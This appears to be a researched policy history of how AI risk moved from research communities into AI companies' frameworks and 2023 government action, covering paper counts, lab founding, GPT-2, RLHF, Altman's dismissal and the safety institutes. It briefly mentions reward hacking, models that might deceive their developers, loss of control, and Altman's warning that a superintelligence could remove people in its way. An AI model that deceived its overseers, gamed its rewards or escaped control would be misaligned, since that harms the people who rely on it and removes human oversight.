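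The best counts of AI safety and ethics papers come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms from safety research and 102 from ethics research, then had a language model discard papers that were not about either field. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

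| Year | Safety and ethics papers |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 |
| 2021 | 667 |
| 2022 | 938 |
| 2023 | 1,181 |
| 2024 | 1,871 |
| 2025 (without NeurIPS and ICML) | 1,275 |

The number more than tripled in four years, but the conferences were growing too. Papers that matched only safety terms made up just under 3% of the collection. This share overstates the attention to AI risk, because "safety" here includes topics such as robustness, which matter for any product. Conferences had accepted work that reflected the engineering image, but it was still a small part of what they published.

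### Overpopulation on Mars, and harm in the present

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the best-known sceptic within machine learning. In a February 2015 interview, available as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if at all, but that nobody could usefully work on the problem today. He compared it to overpopulation killing people on Mars, which might happen hundreds of years from now if people colonise the planet. Ng had already served on the AAAI's committee on the subject. A year after the interview, he told a conference that he did not object to such committees but did not want to be on one, as Fortune (2016) reported.

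Ng claimed that the danger is remote and that nobody knows how to work on it. *Concrete Problems* answers the second claim, because people could study reward hacking in programs they already had, whatever they thought would happen in the next century. It hardly discusses the first claim and does not answer it.

By 2017 Ng had added a political complaint. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said people were using the hype about evil AI to cover up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. Researchers who studied other present harms objected for similar reasons, and offered their own image of AI as a technology that repeats and spreads the injustices of the society that builds it. On this view a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be harmful, so the important question is whose interests the designers had in mind.

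These researchers had their own conference from 2018, now called FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency. At the first one, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented "Gender Shades", which showed that commercial programs that identify a person's gender from a photograph were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Gebru, Emily Bender and others published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of ever larger language models, at the 2021 conference.

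Roytburg and Miller describe the main complaint on each side. Ethics researchers argue that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. Engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. This reply is weaker than it looks, because preventing some harms requires a law or a decision not to build something, and the engineers had also called the philosophers vague. The distraction argument is hard to test. Safety and ethics researchers published almost the same number of papers between 2020 and 2025, so safety had not crowded ethics out of the conferences, but nobody knows how much ethics research there would have been without the work on safety.

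Safety and ethics researchers mostly worked apart. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in their collection, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same type. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

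They call this a schism, which seems too strong. By their own classification, 51% of these authors had published on both subjects or on a mixture of them. They emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between the two groups, which suggests that a few people hold the fields together. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people in the network having a great many collaborators.

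The divide also appeared in the conferences' rules. Roytburg and Miller point out that calls for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, even at the 2026 conference meant to bring them together. A researcher with a paper on harm from AI therefore had to decide which image it fit before anyone reviewed it.

### Recruits

People were also being recruited to work on the problem, so its new description cannot be the only reason they started. Ahmed and colleagues study AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to the study of existential risk. They describe a typical recruit as a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, and takes a job at a technology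 company to reduce the danger.

In their account, web forums and career advisers brought people in and kept them in touch. Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive made the work urgent. Research papers, many circulated on the community's own forums, supplied the technical content, and prize competitions paid newcomers to try the problems. Members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations and brought the community's assumptions with them.

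This account fits the overlapping names in Puerto Rico, the grants and the two best-known papers, as well as the friendships that Open Philanthropy disclosed. It competes with Baumgartner and Jones's explanation, in which a new image attracts people who had ignored an issue, because here an organised group found the people, paid some of them and taught them the image. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since recruiters needed something that a machine-learning student could work on, and they had little to offer before 2016. Chemistry students also learn from people who want more chemists, so the way people came to hold a belief does not show that the belief is wrong.

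Money made recruiting easier. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the Future Fund, which gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community's influence kept growing.

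## AI companies take decisions on risk, 2010–2023

Many of the people recruited into AI safety went to work for companies that trained large AI models. A conference can reject a paper about a model only after somebody has built the model, whereas a company decides how much computing to use for it, what to train it to do, how to test it and who may use it. The company also decides how much control to keep when it releases the model. If customers reach the model through the company's own servers, the company can change it or switch it off. If the company publishes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back.

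University researchers could once make such decisions about leading models. In the late 2010s, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an academic could still afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model. By 2025, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. People who wanted a say in how the most capable systems were built therefore needed a company, and people worried about AI risk founded one on three occasions.

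### What the founders said

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In an interview with the web forum LessWrong, quoted in *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider*, Legg called AI the "no.1 risk for this century". He also raised the danger with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him made her worry about her children's future.

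Hassabis found his first big investor, Peter Thiel, at a conference on the singularity in San Francisco. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the first £2 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, but he did not share Legg's concern. Thiel had said at the previous year's conference that his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive.

Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that every early lab began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity". By his account, Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first office was near the crossing where Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he compared his company to the Manhattan Project. Mallaby also said that Elon Musk told Hassabis a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered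 that an AI could build its own rocket and follow. Musk then tried unsuccessfully to buy DeepMind.

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had meanwhile read Bostrom. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He did not expect it to be malicious, but wrote that it might remove people who were in its way, just as people wash their hands without hating bacteria. In a follow-up post, copied in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he asked governments to regulate the technology. In June 2015 he said that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) took the remark from Business Insider.

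In December 2015 Altman and Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) said that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it arrived, a leading institution ought to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Its backers committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

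OpenAI at first proposed to make AI safe partly by sharing it, so that no single company would control it. Its original announcement promised to distribute AI as widely "as is possible safely", wording copied in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely". *Should AI Be Open*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's site, objected to the sharing plan at once. It imagined that the inventors of a cheap nuclear bomb post the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise it, and that both hemispheres are in ruins within a week.

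By April 2018 OpenAI had a charter and a more definite aim, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also feared a race that left no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI's later principles omit this promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

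The charter comes close to an open statement of venue shopping, except that its writers built a new institution and made themselves its decision-makers instead of taking AI risk to an existing one.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that "a major reason Anthropic exists" was the need to do safety research on frontier models. The founders of these companies started from much the same danger as Bill Joy, but he had concluded that people should give up some research, while they concluded that careful people should do it first. Their image of responsible development presented the danger of AI as a reason to build it.

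### DeepMind's ethics board

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014 for roughly $600 million, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hodson reported that a separate agreement would put the board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper, the agreement gave a small committee more authority over AI risk than any government had claimed.

Nobody outside the company could tell whether the board had ever changed a decision. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and received one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened, was "progressing very well" and dealt with confidential matters. Secrecy can be reasonable when a board discusses unreleased technology.

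Google also owned and funded DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A later blog post, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, accuses Google of breaking the terms of the sale by letting the American military use its models for essentially any purpose. Whether or not Google broke those terms, the founders had given up most of their power to enforce them when they sold the company.

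### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a paragraph in plausible English. OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters instead of the full model's 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it hoped to start a discussion about publishing such models.

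Over the next nine months OpenAI released two larger versions and then, in November, the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's staff made each of these decisions. They consulted outside researchers, who could not veto a release.

Some machine-learning researchers called the announcement a publicity stunt, and others complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use. The attention certainly helped OpenAI, but that doesn't show that its concern was false. The more serious weakness was that the decision bound only OpenAI. In August two recent graduates of Brown University trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it.

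The harms OpenAI named were deliberate misuse by people, not AI risk. Still, the episode changed how release was treated. Researchers at a conference normally publish unless there is a reason not to, but OpenAI had treated publication as something its developers must justify. It then withheld the parameters of its next large model, GPT-3, which also suited the company because it was starting to sell access.

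### Human feedback becomes a product

GPT-3 often continued a user's request instead of answering it. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. OpenAI dealt with this by adapting the method that Christiano and colleagues had used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The rankings guided the model's training, as choices between clips had guided the robot's. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with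 175 billion.

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers and described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. OpenAI's managers had chosen and instructed the contractors who helped train the model, so the managers had largely decided whose preferences counted. During training they told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. The resulting model was more obedient but not always safer. When researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

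People who worried about AI risk disagreed about whether this was safety work. Anthropic argued that it was, because later safety methods depended on it and because companies will invest more in safety if it also makes their models more useful. That argument is plausible, but it leaves out the drawback that a method that makes a model pleasant to use also helps sell it, and sales pay for larger models.

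In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way, and the release made that drawback harder to ignore. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that he visited Hassabis soon afterwards and heard him say "this is war". Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

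### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By 2023 OpenAI sold its models through a subsidiary that had raised billions of dollars from investors, whose returns were capped. OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. The founders had designed this structure in case safety and profit conflicted.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave. They claimed the directors had said that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

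There is little evidence that Altman's dismissal was a fight over AI risk that the safety side lost. A law firm that investigated for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, a director who had left the board, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. If so, safety was part of the dispute, but the directors' complaint was that they couldn't do their job.

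The board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, but most of the company's value lay in its staff and the computing that Microsoft supplied, both of which could go elsewhere within days. The Atomic Energy Commission's licensing power would have been much weaker if owners could have moved their reactors to a friendlier regulator that quickly.

### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies named capabilities that would make a model dangerous and committed in advance to safeguards. They didn't have to argue about whether a catastrophe was likely, because a sceptic could accept the rules while expecting no model ever to reach the threshold.

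Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially easier than a search engine or textbook does, or if it showed early signs that it could act autonomously. OpenAI instead rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
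|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tested | Help with catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons; autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy |
| When to test during training | At every fourfold increase in effective computing (computing adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months | At every twofold increase in effective computing |
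| Required safeguards | At level 3, security against most thieves other than states, and no release if expert testers can get catastrophic help from the model | Release only if the risk is medium or lower after safeguards; further development only if it is high or lower |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Stop the release or development |
| Who decides | The company's directors approve changes to the policy, after consulting a trust with no financial stake in the company | The chief executive or a delegate decides, on the advice of an internal group; the directors can overrule |

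Anthropic also reserved an emergency exception. It might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a rogue state or other reckless actor seemed about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The reason for such a clause is easy to understand, but a company in a race could easily come to think that it applied.

The frameworks gave the companies public rules that outsiders could cite against them. DeepMind's ethics board never had such rules. But each company wrote its own rules, ran or commissioned the tests, judged the results and could amend the rules, as both later did. At OpenAI, the board was the final check on the chief executive, and the previous board had tried and failed to remove him a month earlier.

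### Whom the image served

The image of responsible development was useful to the companies, and critics have argued that this is the most important fact about it. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which executives warn that their technology could be catastrophic, present themselves as the people to make it safe, and conclude that they must build it before someone worse does. Unlike the tobacco industry, which denied that its product was dangerous, AI companies can use the danger as a selling point. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) adds that talk of catastrophic risk can serve commercial and political interests while shutting down debate about discrimination and other harms that AI already causes.

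Matuschak makes a narrower complaint in *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*. He argues that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to go faster, and that the company does not explain why it expects to resist them. The criticism seems fair. *Core views* concedes that safety research might speed up dangerous technology and calls the choice "a balancing act", but says little about who would notice if the company got the balance wrong.

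The companies reply that only people who work with frontier models can study the risk properly. Anthropic gives several reasons. Larger models sometimes acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, and the worst problems, such as a model deceiving its developers, may appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing others will require evidence from large models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise reports that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

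These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for the same organisation to own the models, sell them and judge its own tests. A government laboratory could study the models, or a law could require companies to give independent researchers access. Anthropic itself planned to let an outside organisation evaluate its models.

The founders' early statements count against the most cynical version of the critics' case. Altman published his warning before he had OpenAI to promote, and Legg was worried when DeepMind had nothing to sell, so they were probably sincere. Their belief could still be convenient, however, and later employees had salaries and shares that depended on it.

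### Had they formed a monopoly?

Labs, evaluators and funders had many of the personal and financial links expected in a policy monopoly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, and its executive director joined OpenAI's board. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. METR's staff advised Anthropic on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Transformer reports that METR's founder also came from a frontier lab, and that METR hired from Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. Transformer's criticism of this circle is more credible because Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

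There are also signs of control over information. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and come from one company, but the behavior they describe resembles how insiders in a monopoly protect its image.

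The AI companies do not fit the rest of the policy monopoly pattern. The nuclear insiders shared a programme and one regulator, while the AI companies were rivals. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI to compete with Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to compete with it. None of them could stop Meta from publishing the parameters of its Llama 2 model in July 2023. The image was not widely accepted either, since the ethics researchers had been attacking it for years. A monopoly's insiders usually tell outsiders that there is nothing to worry about, but these insiders were telling them that the technology might kill everyone, a warning likely to attract politicians' interest.

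Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues suggest a better target when they ask who sets the agenda for frontier AI and who controls the means of producing it. By 2023 a few companies made those decisions in private and also controlled much of the evidence about risk. METR could test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. This power to exclude outsiders would matter more once governments wanted to know what the models could do.

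## Governments take up AI risk in 2023

Governments had policies on AI long before 2023, but those policies barely addressed AI risk. Officials mostly saw AI as a source of economic growth, and the dangers they discussed were discrimination, lost privacy and falling behind a rival country. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the British prime minister had hosted an international summit on the most advanced models, and the American president had ordered the developers of such models to report to the government.

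### What officials saw in AI before ChatGPT

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines how the US government understood AI, using the 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government listed as central to its AI strategy. Schiff sorted more than 4,100 paragraphs from them by the problems, solutions and frames they contained. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a writer emphasises, which is close to what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy image. Schiff distinguished an innovation frame (AI as a source of growth), a geopolitical frame (AI as a contest with countries such as China) and an ethics frame (AI as a cause of social harms such as discrimination).

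Ethics came up in 57 of the documents but was the most frequent frame in only 12. Innovation was the most frequent in 40, and geopolitics in 4. The "problem" officials mentioned most often was the need to realise AI's benefits. They often valued ethics because it would help people accept the technology. For example, they wanted AI to be fair partly because an unfair system would lose the public's trust and slow adoption.

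Schiff also recorded the events that officials gave as reasons to act. About 96% were technical advances, military developments and similar events. The warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the best-known about AI risk in the previous decade, were "hardly present" in the government's strategy documents. Schiff did all the sorting himself, and the documents come mainly from executive agencies, so they may not reflect what legislators thought.

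British politicians had considered AI risk before 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a 2018 report by the House of Lords committee on AI, whose members had discussed superintelligent machines but decided that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were "far more mundane". Much like the AAAI's panel of AI researchers in 2009, the committee considered the danger and set it aside. In 2019 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but he did not follow this with any policy. In July 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

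The public might have pushed politicians to take AI more seriously. Schiff (2024) tested this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, using about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify how the texts framed AI, then compared the weekly counts. The table shows how many more messages members of Congress posted when the public's messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly number usually varied.

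| Subject of the messages | Congress's usual number a week | Extra messages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% (not statistically significant) |
| Competition with other countries | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's messages was associated with only 2.4% more messages from the public. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI generally and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The claim about ethics is less secure than the rest. Congress posted only about two messages a week on ethics, and an effect of 13%, which might be due to chance, is not clearly different from one of 20%, which probably isn't. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and a news story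 could have prompted both groups to post at once.

The ethics frame nevertheless grew from almost none of Congress's messages about AI to about half in three years, while its share of the public's messages rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Politicians apparently got their interest in ethics from somewhere other than the public. Neither study has a separate frame for AI risk. Schiff mentions in a note that an "AI safety" frame became popular later.

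### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Officials, like everyone else, could now try an advanced AI system for themselves. The British government already saw AI as an opportunity, and ChatGPT at first strengthened that view. In a policy paper in March 2023, the government said that regulating large language models would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. In April it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to develop Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage people to adopt the technology. This looked like the start of a Downsian mobilisation, in which an enthusiastic government sets up an institution to promote something.

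In late March the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. The leading companies did not pause, but Ritchie and colleagues report that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a Commons debate on data protection, where he argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords committee, complained that the government's plans amounted to "toothless exhortation".

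On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped start the deep-learning boom, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He attributed the change to improvements in the technology rather than to other people's warnings. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there.

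The US Senate took up the subject on 16 May, when Sam Altman testified before a Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. He then quoted Altman's 2015 description of superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman had meant extinction, but he answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. The senators had come to the subject through ChatGPT and their memory of social media, and at least one of them did not yet share the image of AI risk that Altman had described in 2015.

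That image became much more visible two weeks later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The centre said it wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and to show how many people shared them. This fits a theory that people often keep an unpopular worry to themselves until they see others express it, and that many then speak up at once. Signing the statement also required a much smaller commitment than signing the pause letter had, since a company could sign it and carry on training.

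The same three chief executives met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they discussed how serious the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced one, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He also made Hogarth head of the taskforce and turned its work towards safety. The summit also suited Sunak because his government was looking for a global role after Britain left the European Union and had no hope of building models on the same scale as the United States or China.

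Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and on 1 and 2 November governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England.

Some of these steps clearly led to others. Collins cited the pause letter, von der Leyen used the words of the extinction statement, and the executives proposed a summit to Sunak shortly before he announced one. Other connections are weaker. Hogarth had signed the pause letter, but Sunak may have appointed him for other reasons. Hinton and Blumenthal were reacting mainly to the technology. Attention would also have risen quickly, without positive feedback, if everyone had noticed ChatGPT and GPT-4 independently. The evidence suggests that better AI started the rise in attention,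 and that people's reactions to each other then helped spread it from scientists and executives to heads of government.

### News coverage and hearings

Press coverage may have added to the process. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, studied whether Congress reacts out of proportion to sudden bursts of news. They compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. A "media storm", in their definition, has three features:

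- Coverage of a topic rises by at least 150% from one week to the next.
- The topic takes up at least 20% of the front page.
- The burst lasts at least a week.

They found 61 such storms on domestic topics, including Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting. They then estimated how a topic's share of front-page stories over three months affected its share of hearings in the next month:

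extra share of hearings for each extra percentage point of coverage = 0.26 + 0.13 × number of storm months in the previous three

Without a media storm, one more percentage point of coverage was associated with 0.26 percentage points more of Congress's hearings. The figure rose to 0.39 after one storm month and 0.52 after two, double the figure without a storm. Walgrave and colleagues argue that politicians ignore most news because there is too much of it, but once a story is big enough, they also start watching each other, and none wants to be the last to respond.

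The formula describes how steeply hearings rise with coverage, not how many hearings a storm produces. The full estimates also include a drop of 2.4 points for each storm month. Each point of coverage adds 0.13 points, so a topic in a storm gets more hearings than an equally covered topic without one only if it fills about 18% of the front page over the three months. When the researchers analysed months with and without storms separately, they again found a larger effect with storms, but the difference was only marginally significant.

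AI probably did not fill a fifth of the *New York Times* front page for a whole week in 2023, so the study does not show that a media storm caused the Senate hearing. Its more useful finding here is that coverage predicted later hearings and, less strongly, hearings predicted later coverage. Altman's testimony is a plausible example of a hearing that led to coverage, because a chief executive asking senators to regulate his industry is news.

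### A target that governments could regulate

In 2023 people worried about AI risk had a much narrower target than the one Bill Joy proposed in 2000. They focused on "frontier AI", which came to mean the most capable general-purpose models. These models might have abilities that threaten public safety, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

The argument for regulating only these models depended on the cost of training them. The computing used to train the most capable models was growing about fourfold each year, so only a few companies could afford to build one. A government could therefore supervise those companies and leave thousands of others alone. Officials could start by counting the operations used to train a model, without having to decide whether it was intelligent or had goals. At the Senate hearing, Altman had already proposed an agency to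 license models above some level of capability.

Negotiators working on the European Union's AI Act later set a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which they presumed that a general-purpose model posed a "systemic risk". Only a handful of models exceeded this threshold at the time. Biden's order set a threshold ten times higher for most models, which no existing model was thought to have reached, and a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that biosecurity was one of the few subjects on which the long order was specific.

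The amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold will miss them. Critics also argued that frontier regulation would concentrate power and direct effort towards speculative threats. Ritchie and colleagues report these objections fairly, but they are not neutral. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute, and Markus Anderljung was the lead writer of the 2023 paper that made the case for frontier AI regulation.

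The phrase still spread quickly. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed a Frontier Model Forum in July, and in September the British government renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce. The name suited the companies because it described their products as both dangerous and the most advanced in the world. It also suited politicians, because someone who thought extinction far-fetched could still want to know whether a new model would help terrorists.

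The summit's declaration shows how much the image of AI risk had changed by the time governments adopted it. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the signatories defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, and listed deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote of possible "catastrophic" harm but did not use the word "extinction".

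The summit's discussions covered misuse, unexpected abilities, loss of control and AI's effects across society. Governments now considered AI risk worth studying but had not accepted that it was imminent. On loss of control, the delegates concluded that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled" and did not present an existential risk, though they agreed to work out which decisions people should never hand to an AI.

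The summit had invited countries outside the usual groups of rich democracies, including Kenya, Indonesia and China. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean much less. The declaration had 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the European Union, but signing it created no legal obligations.

### What the summit left behind

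Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own institute at the same time. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process leading up to the summit strongly influenced all three, which is some evidence that governments were copying each other, not just reaching the same conclusion separately. The table compares these institutes with the European Union's AI Office, which started in the same period but has much greater authority.

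| Institution | Budget reported in 2024 | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 | Test models, carry out research and organise international cooperation |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 | Test models and develop standards |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Test models and develop standards |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Test models and enforce rules on companies under the AI Act |

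The first three institutes had no regulatory powers. They could not license a model or stop its release, so they had much less authority than the Atomic Energy Commission had over reactors. Like the nonprofit METR, they also depended on companies to let them test unreleased models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that when his company gave the British institute access, its staff were "just instantly running large-scale tests". His praise is good evidence that the staff were competent, but it also shows that testing began when the company decided to cooperate.

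The British government announced the £100 million in April, before the extinction statement and Sunak's interest in a summit, for a taskforce mainly meant to promote AI. The money was therefore not a sudden increase in spending on AI risk. The institution's purpose changed between April and November, and that change is a clearer effect of the new policy image than the budget is.

The institutes also had close links with industry. The British institute hired researchers from leading AI companies, which helped it understand those companies' models. Araujo and colleagues report concerns that these links might make the institutes less impartial, along with complaints that the institutes duplicated existing bodies and paid too little attention to fairness and bias.

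Only Biden's order placed a new legal duty on frontier labs that year. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above the threshold and to share their safety test results, but it did not require a model to pass any test. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose systems to the bill, which did not pass until 2024.

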